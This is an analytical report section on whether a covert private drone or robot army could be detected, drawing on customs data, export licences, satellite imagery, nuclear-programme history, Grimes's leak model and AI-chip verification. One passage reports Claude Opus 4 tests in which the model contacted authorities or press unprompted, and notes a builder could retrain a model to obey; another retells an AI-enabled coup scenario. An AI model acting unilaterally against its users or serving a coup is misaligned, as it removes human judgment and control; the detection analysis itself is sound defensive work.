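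Four listings from 50 leads is a rate of 8 per cent, far better than the one in 1,000 chance in the satellite example. Six from 3,080 is only 0.2 per cent. Both rates are minimums, because some of the unlisted companies may also have been buying for weapons programmes. The pilot didn't measure how many such buyers the methods missed, so nobody can calculate the methods' detection rate.

The results are encouraging for monitoring state weapons programmes, which keep buying for decades and have known buyers that investigators can start from. Investigators would have no list of known buyers for a first private drone army. They could still use the autoencoder, but it would need a baseline for normal trade in an industry that changes every few months. A hostile builder's orders might look much like those of a fast-growing robotics start-up, and the orders of many honest start-ups would look just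 as unusual.

### Each force compared with normal trade

The table below compares the forces with world output in 2025 and with Russia's 2024 battery imports from China. The battery shares are based on the price of car batteries, so the true figures for drone batteries could be several times higher.

| Force | Share of world output in 2025 | Batteries as a share of Russia's imports from China |
|---|---|---|
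| Raid | 0.006% of drones | Under 0.01% |
| Capital | 0.06% of drones; 0.4% of the scarcest robot gears | About 0.25% |
| Campaign | No published world total for engines of this type | Under 1% |
| Garrison | 40% of the scarcest robot gears | About 18% |

By Denain and Rivière's component counts, the garrison force would also need a fifth of the world's strain wave gears, the compact type used in wrists and fingers. It would need about 16 per cent of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, and just over 4 per cent of servo motors. Public production data for these parts are scarce, and Denain and Rivière think the production totals are probably too low, so the real shares may be smaller. Even so, gear makers would notice a customer that wanted two fifths of their output.

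A builder that bought its 2,000 ground robots as finished humanoids would be far more conspicuous than one that bought parts, because the order would equal 12.5 per cent of the humanoids made in 2025. The manufacturer would know the customer's name and would probably provide software and repairs. It would also have good commercial reasons to ask how such an important buyer was using the robots, though a warehouse company might give a convincing answer.

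Russia's purchases are the best comparison for the campaign force, because Russia launched about 55,000 long-range drones in 2025. Sanctions officials, intelligence services and journalists had reasons to look for the parts, and they found many of them. A private buyer of 60,000 engines would therefore very likely leave some trace abroad, but it might receive many of the engines before anyone identified it as the buyer.

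### When nothing crosses a border

Customs data are least useful when the builder is in the country that makes the parts. Denain and Rivière note that in China, robot makers, their suppliers and their customers are in the same manufacturing clusters. A builder there could obtain every motor, battery and gear without creating a customs record. Foreign analysts would see at most indirect effects, such as longer delivery times or a fall in exports. An order the size of the garrison force would probably cause both, but an order for 0.4 per cent of the gear supply would cause neither.

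The builder's own government could still have useful records. China's tax authority collects electronic invoices that identify the buyer, the seller and the goods. The United States has no national value-added tax and no equivalent database, so it would have to seek records from individual companies. Either government would then have to infer the purpose of ordinary purchases, as customs analysts do.

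An American builder would probably leave more import records than a Chinese one. President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) cites a finding that many American drone makers depend heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and lithium-ion batteries. It imposes a 100 per cent duty on drones over 25 kilograms, on drones with thermal cameras and on some components, and a 25 per cent duty on lighter drones.

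These tariffs may also improve the data. Thomson Reuters' *United States announces Section 232 tariffs on unmanned aircraft systems* (2026) describes a further 25 per cent duty on specified parts "imported for use in" unmanned aircraft systems. GHY's *U.S. Imposes New Section 232 Tariffs on Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Components* (2026) reports that customs has issued new codes for importers and that the duty on these parts begins on 9 February 2027. American statistics might then separate drone motors from other motors, but a delivery company's imports and a hostile builder's would still be recorded under the same code.

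The proclamation also lets companies building an approved American drone factory import parts and equipment duty-free, in volumes that match the factory's expected output. The government can require audited reports from them. For these companies at least, officials would know the planned capacity and could question any imports that exceeded it.

### Export licences

China's newest drone export rules took effect on 18 November 2026. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry issued them jointly with the customs service and the military's equipment department. Exporters must obtain a licence before they ship the listed goods. The criteria are technical and set no minimum quantity, so even a single listed engine needs a licence.

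*China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) gives the main thresholds. The controls cover drones that can fly beyond the operator's view for at least three hours, piston and other aircraft engines above 16 kilowatts, and turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust. They also cover specially designed autopilots and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. The radio rule relates most closely to an autonomous force because it concerns how many machines a few people can command. Exporters of drones that fly between 30 minutes and three hours and can cope with strong wind follow a simpler procedure, but must still file information before each shipment.

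The engine rule is directly relevant to the campaign force. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) confirms that it covers some engines used in the Shahed-type drones assembled at Alabuga, though Ukraine's sanctions commissioner says the rules still don't cover other critical parts. By early December the controls had been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time for their effect to show in trade statistics. They are less relevant to the capital force, because most FPV drones fly for under half an hour and the rules don't cover ground robots.

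The United States, by contrast, loosened its export controls on smaller drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the endurance threshold for its national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours but kept its restrictions on exports for military users and uses. Below the new threshold, only anti-terrorism controls apply, according to Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026). The change should help ordinary exporters, but licensing officials will see fewer small-drone orders before export.

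### Banks, explosives and guns

Banks see payments whether or not goods cross a border. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. They must also report transactions of $5,000 or more that they have reason to think are suspicious, usually within 30 days of noticing them. A bank would normally have no reason to report a $1 million payment from a drone company to a battery supplier. The US Treasury's financial-crimes office received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 financial year, so even a report about the right company might not be examined for a long time.

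Explosives rules apply to much smaller transactions. In the United States, a company needs a federal licence or permit to make, import, sell or receive commercial explosives. It must record what enters and leaves its stores, and report any theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it. European Union rules require a unique code on most explosives for civil use, so that police can trace them to their last recorded owner. The capital force's ten tonnes would be an ordinary quantity for a quarry, but a robotics company applying for a permit would have to explain why it needed explosives.

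The rules on guns for the ground robots are even stricter. US law bars private ownership of machine guns made since May 1986, and licensed manufacturers must register each new one with the federal government, so a private builder would face legal restrictions on even one new machine gun.

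## What intelligence services and insiders have revealed

Someone who knows a factory's purpose may reveal it when purchase records and satellite images leave it unclear, as often happened in past weapons programmes. Nobody has yet had to find a private robot army, so the closest evidence comes from states' secret weapons programmes, mostly nuclear.

### How long secret programmes stayed secret

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts four clear clandestine nuclear efforts that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The table lists the first three with four older programmes. The dates are approximate, and intelligence services may have known about some of the programmes before the public did.

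| Programme | Secret work began | Outsiders learned of it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | 1942 | Almost at once (Soviet Union) | Spies inside the project |
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | Early 1970s | 1989 | A defector |
| Israel's reactor at Dimona | About 1958 | 1960 | Reports from people in Israel, aerial photographs |
| South Africa's bombs | Early 1970s | Suspected in 1977, confirmed in 1993 | Images of a test site, then the president's announcement |
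| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, a defector |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |

Four of the seven programmes took more than five years to confirm, while each benchmark force would be built within one year. A faster programme might be discovered sooner because it has to hire and buy more each month. But the sample excludes programmes that were never found, so the true delays could be longer.

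A building can be visible to satellites and still go unrecognised. Syria's reactor stood in the open near the Euphrates, but Syria had covered it with an outer shell that hid its shape. American officials said in 2008 that photographs taken inside had helped identify it as a reactor.

The surest way to find hidden nuclear weapons is through someone who knows where they are, according to the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. A house-sized building could hold hundreds of bombs, and a cheating state would probably choose an ordinary warehouse with few staff and little traffic. Instruments can detect the weapons' radiation only within about 100 metres, and shielding easily blocks it. The same reasoning applies to finished drones. If a small drone takes up a tenth of a square metre, the capital force's 10,000 drones would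 cover 1,000 square metres of floor, or much less if stored on shelves.

### How accurate the estimates have been

A government needs to know how far a programme has got, as well as whether it exists. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb ranged from 1953 to twenty years away to never (Houghton, 2014, *(W)Archives*), but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

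Later errors were often overestimates. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery reviewed US intelligence analyses and found a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study that Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, catalogues the failures and reports that analysts overestimated some programmes and underestimated others. Good Authority describes a comparison of American, British and German archives that also covers both false alarms and surprises.

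These studies score predictions about countries that analysts were already watching. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, for example, gives the share of correct assessments for each country. Such scores don't measure how often a service would notice an unknown group. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* doesn't measure this either. It records 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants and marks those that a state may have built in secret, but a plant can enter the data only after somebody has learned of it.

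One explanation for the overestimates is that analysts gave too much weight to what a country could build and too little to whether it had decided to build it. The same habit would cause more false alarms with robots, because dozens of companies could build the capital force.

How intelligence work is organised seems to matter too. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson summarises the argument of Houghton's later book that US atomic intelligence worked against Nazi Germany because one general controlled the whole effort, and failed against the Soviet Union because the work was less centralised. Evidence of a private army would also be scattered, with imports in customs files, payments in bank reports and explosives permits in a third office.

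Even a friendly country's activities can be hard to uncover. The United States struggled to learn what Israel, a close partner, was doing at Dimona, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*.

### Why bombs are an imperfect comparison

A nuclear programme is easier to recognise than a drone factory. It needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which almost no private company has a reason to make. Allison and Herzog note that producing these materials takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, so inspectors have concentrated on that stage. Assembly can take place in small laboratories and is much harder to observe. Every part of drone production except the explosives resembles the assembly stage, and a builder can give an innocent explanation for nearly every purchase.

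But the states in the table had advantages that a private group lacks. They controlled the police, and they could close whole towns to visitors and imprison or kill anyone who talked. A private group's neighbours can ring a newspaper, and a court can order a search.

After South Africa had dismantled its six bombs, international inspectors used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its daily output over its whole life. The result matched the declared stock of weapons-grade uranium to within 25 kilograms, or about 5 per cent. An auditor might be able to check a drone company the same way. If the company bought 80,000 motors and sold 10,000 four-motor drones, it should still have 40,000 motors or be able to explain where they went. The National Academies warn that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate, so the auditor would have to compare them with the suppliers' copies.

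### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes wanted to know how long a large conspiracy could last. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of exposing it each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. For a group of constant size:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

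N is the number of people who know, t is the number of years, and p is each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given year.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals by assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out:

- PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), lasted about six years. With 30,000 insiders, that gives a rate of 4.09 in a million.
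- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, went on for 25 years after penicillin became available. With 6,700 insiders, the rate is 4.20 in a million.
- The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests came out after six years. With 500 insiders, the rate is 245 in a million.

Putting these numbers back into the formula reproduces all three rates. Grimes used the lowest rate. The next table applies the lowest and highest rates to groups of different sizes.

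| People who know | Low rate, one year | Low rate, five years | High rate, one year | High rate, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 20% | 66% |
| 20,000 | 7.6% | 32% | 63% | 99% |

At the low rate, a workforce of 20,000, about what the campaign force needs, would have a 92 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year. That is hard to believe. Grimes mentions that Watergate, a much smaller conspiracy, came out quickly. Internal documents from the Yelabuga plant leaked within a few years of its start.

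The rate is so low because Grimes chose every number to favour the conspirators. The aim was to refute beliefs such as a faked moon landing, and the argument is stronger if the secret would leak even under those assumptions. The PRISM case counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, the rate would be 123 in a million, 30 times as high. The low rate is a deliberate minimum rather than a typical value, so it doesn't show that a secret army would be safe from leaks.

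Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* objects that three cases form no pattern, that Grimes guessed the headcounts, and that the sample leaves out secrets nobody exposed. Leaving those out would make the estimated leak rates too high. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks the inflated headcounts outweigh it. The Dutch sceptics' site Kloptdatwel notes that the formula counts only leaks from inside, not discovery by police or satellites.

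*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error in the formula for groups whose size changes, but the results for constant groups still stand. Another flaw affects very large groups. The part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure within a year never rises above 63 per cent, however many people know. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied nearly the same leak rate week by week and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees would have an even chance of exposure within 11 weeks. The yearly version of the formula gives 37 weeks. For 20,000 people at the low rate, the difference between the two versions is negligible.

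The weakest assumption may be that one leak is enough. In the FBI case, Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. People raised ethical objections to the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. A worker's warning about a robot factory could also be ignored, especially if the company had a plausible story and powerful friends.

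Nobody has measured p for a plot to seize a state. The high rate seems closer for ordinary employees, such as someone hired to pack batteries, who have strong reasons to talk if they discover what their work is for. The low rate may suit a small group of committed plotters chosen for loyalty, since they face life in prison if the plot is exposed. N also counts only people who know about the plot. In Operation Spider's Web, which Russia failed to detect, even the people who made the drones did not know.

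### Estimates for hidden AI chips

Researchers who study AI treaties face a related problem, because a state might secretly keep enough computer chips to train a dangerous AI system. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China account for nearly all such chips and inspect the data centres that hold them.

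The group's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power a competent Chinese effort could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's total. The central estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later.

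Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts the traceable share of advanced AI chips at 98.5 per cent. Alexander contributed some writing to the scenario. The chips are traceable because only a few companies design or make them, those companies' customer records show where they went, and most are in huge data centres. Rodriguez and Cox put the share of chips in large data centres that a state could declare at about 99 per cent.

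The AI Futures Project also puts a covert project's chance of winning in this scenario at under 10 per cent. To win, the project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough with few chips, so the figure doesn't mean that inspectors would find 90 per cent of such projects. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

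Chip tracing is less complete at present. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It estimates that further work would reduce the number untraced to about a million. That remainder is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The paper cannot fully rule out a hidden site with 100,000 H100 equivalents, but describes such a site as difficult to conceal.

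This kind of accounting would work much better for humanoid robots than for small drones. If investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of each product, the untraced 1.5 per cent of drones made in 2025 would be 240,000, enough for the small-drone part of 24 capital forces. The untraced share of that year's humanoids would be 240. At late 2026 production rates, it would be about 1,000 a year, half of what one capital force needs. A few large companies make most humanoids and know their customers, as chip makers do, while Ukraine alone has about 500 drone makers. But tracing finished humanoids would not help against a builder that made its own robots from parts.

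The computers that control a force could also reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. On Binder's assumptions, a garrison force that did as much thinking as people would need servers drawing 80 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 H100s. Inspectors looking for illegal AI training might therefore find a robot army's control centre before anyone found the robots. Smaller forces with simple onboard computers would avoid this kind of detection.

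### Concealment against detection technology

AI may make a weapons programme easier to hide while also improving the search for it. Allison and Herzog modelled this contest mathematically for nuclear weapons, scoring the ability to conceal a programme at 20 and the ability to detect one at 50. The scores have no units, and the results depend on the gap between them.

Concealment technology improves along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, driven by commercial AI and better manufacturing. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis. The normal path adds 5 points to detection in year three and 4 in year seven. A "moonshot" investment adds 12 points in year one and 10 in each of years three and six, and makes detection more sensitive to each point of advantage.

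The model converts the gap into a chance of detection of at least 10 per cent. It also assumes a chance of about 5 per cent a year that some state starts a secret weapons programme. In one version, that chance can rise to as much as four times its starting level once concealment is far enough ahead to tempt other states. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

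| Growth of concealment technology | Normal detection | Moonshot | Normal detection, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI: doubles in 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI: doubles in 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI: doubles in 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI improves moderately but hardly helps if AI improves very fast. When progress is fast, they favour controls on the technology itself or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. In their model, when concealment is improving quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

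The model is intended as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and its numbers deserve little weight. With the starting scores, the formula gives a secret programme less than a one in 100,000 chance of evading detection today, even though Iraq's programme went largely unnoticed by inspectors for years. Because that starting chance is so low, nearly all the risk in the table comes from the years after concealment overtakes detection, and the assumed growth rates largely determine when that happens.

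The 5 per cent rate also has weak support. Allison and Herzog compare it with the two new programmes uncovered since 1991, which give a rate of about 6 per cent a year, but that count leaves out any that stayed hidden. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their own formula it would cut the expected number of undetected programmes by only about 6 per cent when concealment is far ahead of detection.

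The contrast between steady commercial progress and occasional government upgrades is more useful than the model's percentages, and it applies strongly to robots. In the model, nuclear detection starts with a 30-point lead because governments have invested in it for decades. No agency inspects the world's robot factories, so detection and concealment might start level. If they did, a hidden programme would have a 45 per cent chance of evading detection under the model.

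### When machines replace the workers

Automation would weaken an old safeguard against conspiracy, the need for many people. A robot plant for the garrison force might employ 800 people instead of 16,000. If every worker knew the plant's purpose, the chance of exposure within a year at the high leak rate would be 16 per cent with 800 workers and at least 62 per cent with 16,000. With 40 workers, the lowest estimate for the plant, it would be about 1 per cent.

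The formula's assumption that each participant decides separately also fails for machines. Ten thousand copies of one AI model will tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so adding copies barely increases the chance that one of them reports the plot. But if the first copy refuses, the builder may lose the whole workforce.

AI systems have already shown some tendency to report crimes. In tests that the AI company Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes wrote to the authorities or the press without being asked when it had access to email and found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. A builder that rented such a model would risk being reported by both the model and the company that ran it. But a builder with its own copy could retrain it to obey, or divide the work so that no copy saw anything suspicious. The AI's refusal is therefore a better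 safeguard against an AI company's customers than against its leaders.

If those leaders are the plotters, the most important insiders may be the engineers who train the model. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether an AI company could hide a sudden jump in its systems' abilities. It says that a leak becomes more likely the larger the development is and the more people know about it, and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably discover it anyway. An automated plant runs on networked computers, which would give those agencies several ways to break in. A spy who broke into one server might obtain designs, orders and production totals that a human conspiracy would never have written down in one place.

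Many people outside the plant would also see parts of the operation. Building the garrison force's plant might take about 800 workers, based on construction figures for robot factories, unless robots did the building too. Gear makers would discuss specifications with the customer, lorry drivers would deliver parts, and fire inspectors and insurers would want to know what was inside. Neighbours might notice a busy factory with an almost empty car park. Few of these people would know enough to count towards Grimes's N, but a tip from one of them could still narrow the search.

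Some analysts expect AI to make such human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and flood the world with false information, so governments will depend more on people with direct access to secrets. Automation could also reduce the number of those people, leaving intelligence services competing to recruit a few engineers.

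Governments could make it easier for the remaining insiders to come forward. The National Academies suggest laws that forbid taking part in a secret weapons programme, require people to report one and protect those who do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, interviews with researchers and sting operations against people willing to join one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. In a domestic plot, a warning about a president's private robots could be suppressed if the only channel led to the president's own security chief, so insiders would need a way to reach a court, the legislature or the press.

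## Setting the footprint against the detection thresholds

Employees, customs officers and satellite analysts would each see a different part of a hostile build-out. The table below shows the likely result for each kind of observer and each of the four forces, assuming a private builder in a country at peace. "Noticed" and "recognised" mean detected and recognised before the force is ready. Low and high values are in brackets.

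| Force | Floor (m²) | Workers | Cost of machines | Average plant power | Build time | Satellites | Trade and licence records | Intelligence and insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 70 (15–700) | 5 (1–15) | $1.5 million (0.5–4.5) | 2 kW | Weeks to 18 months | Unnoticed | Unnoticed | Unnoticed |
| Capital | 2,800 (1,200–9,000) | 130 (3–210) | $55 million (18–165) | 0.25 MW | 4 months to 2 years | Unnoticed, or noticed if the building is large and new | Parts unnoticed, guns noticed | Probably unnoticed |
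| Campaign | 107,000 (54,000–294,000) | 20,000 (900–26,000) | $3 billion (1–9) | 7 MW | 2 to 3 years | Noticed | Recognised from explosives | Recognised, or only noticed if automated |
| Garrison | 206,000 (100,000–820,000) | 8,000 (40–16,000) | $4 billion (1.3–12) | 23 MW | 1.5 to 3 years | Noticed | Recognised from guns | Recognised, or only noticed if automated |

The central floor areas assume a full year of production, and the build times add the months needed to equip a plant. The shortest build time for the capital force assumes a group that buys its robots and already has a drone factory. The figures for workers building small drones assume ten hours of assembly and testing per drone, and the lowest figures for the larger forces assume that people still do one task in 20. The power figures could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

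The estimate of the campaign force's floor area depends on how many drones Yelabuga makes. If the core halls made the 36,000 a year implied by the leaked documents that Vivdych describes, the force would need 196,000 square metres. At 11,000 a month, it would need only 54,000, but The New Voice of Ukraine reports that rate as Russia's plan for August 2026, not as achieved output. The high value in the table includes the buildings for components.

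At the other end of the scale, the floor area needed to make small drones may still be falling. *'Infrastructure is the weapon'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that defence start-ups hope to fit a drone production line into a shipping container.

### What moves the result most

| Input | Capital force, highest value ÷ lowest | Campaign force, highest value ÷ lowest | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
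| Force size | 100 | 30 | Everything |
| Output density | 8 | 5 | Floor area |
| Months left for production, 3 or 12 | 4 | 4 | Floor area |
| Unit cost | 9 | 9 | Money |
| Share of tasks left to people | 20 | 20 | Workers |

Force size matters most, and estimating it takes political judgement more than engineering. An insider whom part of the state already obeys might need only a tenth of the capital force, or 200 robots and 1,000 small drones. An outsider who had to defeat the army might need ten times the capital force. That would mean 20,000 robots, 100,000 drones and about 28,000 square metres of floor, and would cost $550 million. The outsider would also need 20,000 machine guns, 100 tonnes of explosives and more humanoids than the world made in 2025. Suppliers and licensing officials would very probably notice such a force, and its purpose would be clear to them from the guns.

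A president could order the small version of the capital force through a ministry, so he would find it easiest to hide and have the least need to do so. An outsider without official cover needs the large version, which is harder to hide.

The result for the campaign force is more stable. An attacker who needed only as many drones as Iran launched in the Gulf, about 4,000, could build them in a year on 7,100 square metres. A new hall of that size is still above the working detection threshold for satellites. The warheads would need at least 160 tonnes of explosive, 16 times as much as the capital force would need, so licensing officials would still have good reason to ask questions.

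Automation greatly reduces the risk of exposure by insiders but has much less effect on the other two columns. At Grimes's high leak rate, the chance that at least one of 20,000 informed workers exposes the campaign force within a year is about 99 per cent. With 900 workers it is 20 per cent, and with the capital force's 130 it is 3 per cent. These figures don't use Grimes's yearly formula, which can't exceed 63 per cent. The automated campaign plant still needs 60,000 engines and well over a thousand tonnes of explosives.

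The satellite column is the most sensitive to the thresholds. The campaign force's assembly halls are almost exactly at the working recognition threshold of 100,000 square metres, an estimate that could be wrong tenfold in either direction. Satellite analysts might therefore take the campaign plant for a warehouse, though they would almost certainly see it being built. Even going underground didn't hide Russia's factory, since The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026) illustrates the planned workshops with a satellite image.

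### How much warning

Recognition helps a government only if enough time remains to act:

warning time = build time − time until recognition

Yelabuga is the drone factory case with the best-documented dates. In January 2023 Albatross, a Russian company that makes drones for aerial photography, announced that it would set up production there. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga?* identified the company, its plan to supply the military and the large plant it was building, but could not establish a direct connection to Iran. Analysts had noticed military drone production but had not recognised the main project.

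Albatross's smaller plant made reconnaissance drones mainly for civilian use, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) concluded that it also served to disguise the recruitment of workers for the Shahed factory. Recruiters still often tell prospective workers that they will have jobs in hospitality, services or "modern manufacturing", according to Ukrainska Pravda.

On 9 June 2023 the White House published an intelligence finding that Iran was supplying materials for a drone factory in the zone, together with a satellite image from April. PBS's *U.S. says Iran is helping Russia build an attack drone factory* (2023) reports that US officials thought the plant could be operational early in 2024. The announcement came ten months after fitting-out began and three months before regular production, according to Bermudez and colleagues' dates. American intelligence had recognised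 the factory but apparently overestimated the time left before production. It may have known about the plant before the announcement, so ten months is an upper limit on the delay between the start of fitting-out and detection.

Warning time also depends on when a force counts as ready. Russia fired its drones as it made them, so Ukraine had three months before the factory began to add regularly to the attacks. If Russia had stored the drones until it had 6,000, Ukraine would have had almost 15 months. A campaign force is dangerous long before it is complete, while a capital force can't attempt a coup until it has enough machines.

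The next table applies several known delays to builds of one and two years.

| Case | Time until exposure or sanctions | Warning in a 12-month build | Warning in a 24-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre exported to Russia | About 1.5 months | 10 months | 22 months |
| Engines for the Izhevsk factory | About 9 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| Yelabuga factory | 10 months | 2 months | 14 months |
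| Parts imported by Rustakt | 17 months | None | 7 months |
| Operation Spider's Web | Not exposed in 18 months | None | Unknown |
| Syria's reactor | About 6 years | None | None |

These delays start from different events, such as the first shipments or the start of construction, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Observers in the four Russian cases already knew that Russia wanted drones, so a first private army would probably take longer to recognise. But a government that suspected a factory on its own soil could send inspectors within days, which no one outside Russia could do at the Yelabuga plant.

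Two months of warning might therefore be enough for a government to stop a builder within its own borders, if the police obey and the builder hasn't moved the weapons. The United States could not stop a factory abroad, in Tatarstan, even with warning, and the factory kept growing for at least three years after the White House publicly identified it.

A one-year build would often leave little or no warning, but the larger forces are unlikely to be ready that soon. Yelabuga took 13 months to equip two finished halls. At its later reported rate of 5,500 drones a month, including decoys, it would need another 11 months to make 60,000. On that schedule, a detection delay as long as Yelabuga's would leave 14 months of warning. The capital force might need only four months of production and purchasing, which is shorter than most of the detection delays in the table. Warning would then have to come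 from the slower work of arming the robots, training them to fight and testing them.

### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The campaign and garrison forces are each conspicuous in several ways, and an error in one estimate is unlikely to change that. Each force needs new buildings or very large existing ones, several billion dollars, and either thousands of tonnes of explosives or a large share of the world's precision gears. Only a state or a very large company could build one, and many outsiders would know that something unusual was under way.

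The evidence suggests that the smaller forces would be affordable to produce but might not coerce a government. The raid force would cost about as much as a large house in an expensive city, and Spider's Web showed that a state's agents can carry out such an attack undetected. But that raid won no concession, and nobody has used small drones alone to make a government give in. The capital force is also fairly cheap to make, but officers who have stood aside for a few hundred fellow soldiers might not do so for robots from an unknown factory.

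Sceptics therefore have a strong case that nobody could hide an army large enough to occupy a country. But the same evidence doesn't count against a smaller force controlled by someone whom part of the state already obeys. Supporters of the secret build-out claim can show that a small force is feasible, but they haven't shown that it would be enough.

### Factories that nobody hides

All of this assumes that the builder wants to conceal the factory, but the company in the illustrative scenario of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* has no need to. Its AI systems automate AI research and then other work, including that of all its own employees. With trillions of dollars from sales and investors, it openly builds factories and produces versatile robots on a vast scale. When the government comes to see the company as a monopoly and moves to split it, the chief executive has the robots build swarms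 of tiny drones to "neutralise" key officials, then takes over as head of state while the drones patrol the capital.

Detection succeeds in this story, because the government knows about the factories and is already worried about the company's power. It doesn't know that the chief executive will convert them to make weapons, and the chief executive may not decide to until the government acts. Warning time then starts with the order to convert, so a build-out that took years may give only weeks of warning.

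A large industrial base makes those weeks plausible for small drones. At the lowest density implied by Wing's plans, making the capital force's 10,000 drones in a week would take about 37,000 square metres, roughly one of Yelabuga's original halls. The company in the scenario would have far more floor space. It would also already have robots, and if it still controlled the software of the robots it had sold, part of its army might already be in other companies' warehouses.

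### How fast factories have changed products

Real conversions have taken longer than weeks. Denain and Rivière put the conversion of Ford's car plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles at eight to ten months. By their figure for output per square metre in a mature robot factory, the plant's three million square feet (about 279,000 square metres) could produce 270,000 humanoids a year. After a conversion of similar length, it could make the garrison force in about nine months, so the whole project would take around a year and a half. The project would still need two fifths of the world's supply of the scarcest gears.

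Louisville switched from one kind of car to another. Switching from cars to robots would be harder, but switching from civilian robots to armed ones might be much easier, because the builder keeps the same walking machine and adds a weapon, a mount and new software.

In the Second World War, American carmakers switched to tanks, aircraft and engines. They stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, and Denain and Rivière estimate that annual growth in US tank production rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. But a product very different from a car took longer. Ford broke ground at Willow Run, its bomber plant in Michigan, in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach its goal of one aircraft an hour until 1944. The government could also direct materials and workers to these factories, a power that Denain and Rivière think makes wartime growth unusual, and nobody needed to hide what the factories were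 making.

Under a programme called SkyFoundry, the US Army is converting its own depots and arsenals, which once made tank parts and artillery shells, into a network for producing small drones. *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025) reports a goal of 10,000 drones a month, which is as many as the capital force has in total. The first stage was due by the end of September 2026 and needed no new military construction, according to *Army's initial sprint to produce 10,000 drones a month won't require MILCON* (Schere, 2025). Satellite searches for new buildings could therefore miss much of a conversion like this one.

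Progress has been fastest where the work was familiar. Lieutenant General Christopher Mohan, head of the Army's supply command, told Judson that the depots could make wiring harnesses and some electronics but lacked the machinery for brushless motors. Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois was already 3D-printing drone bodies. According to *Army accelerates sweeping transformation across the organic industrial base* (Gully, 2026), by July 2026 the Tobyhanna depot in Pennsylvania had opened a facility for small-drone parts, and the Army had hired a private firm, Hadrian, to set up another factory at its Red River depot in Texas.

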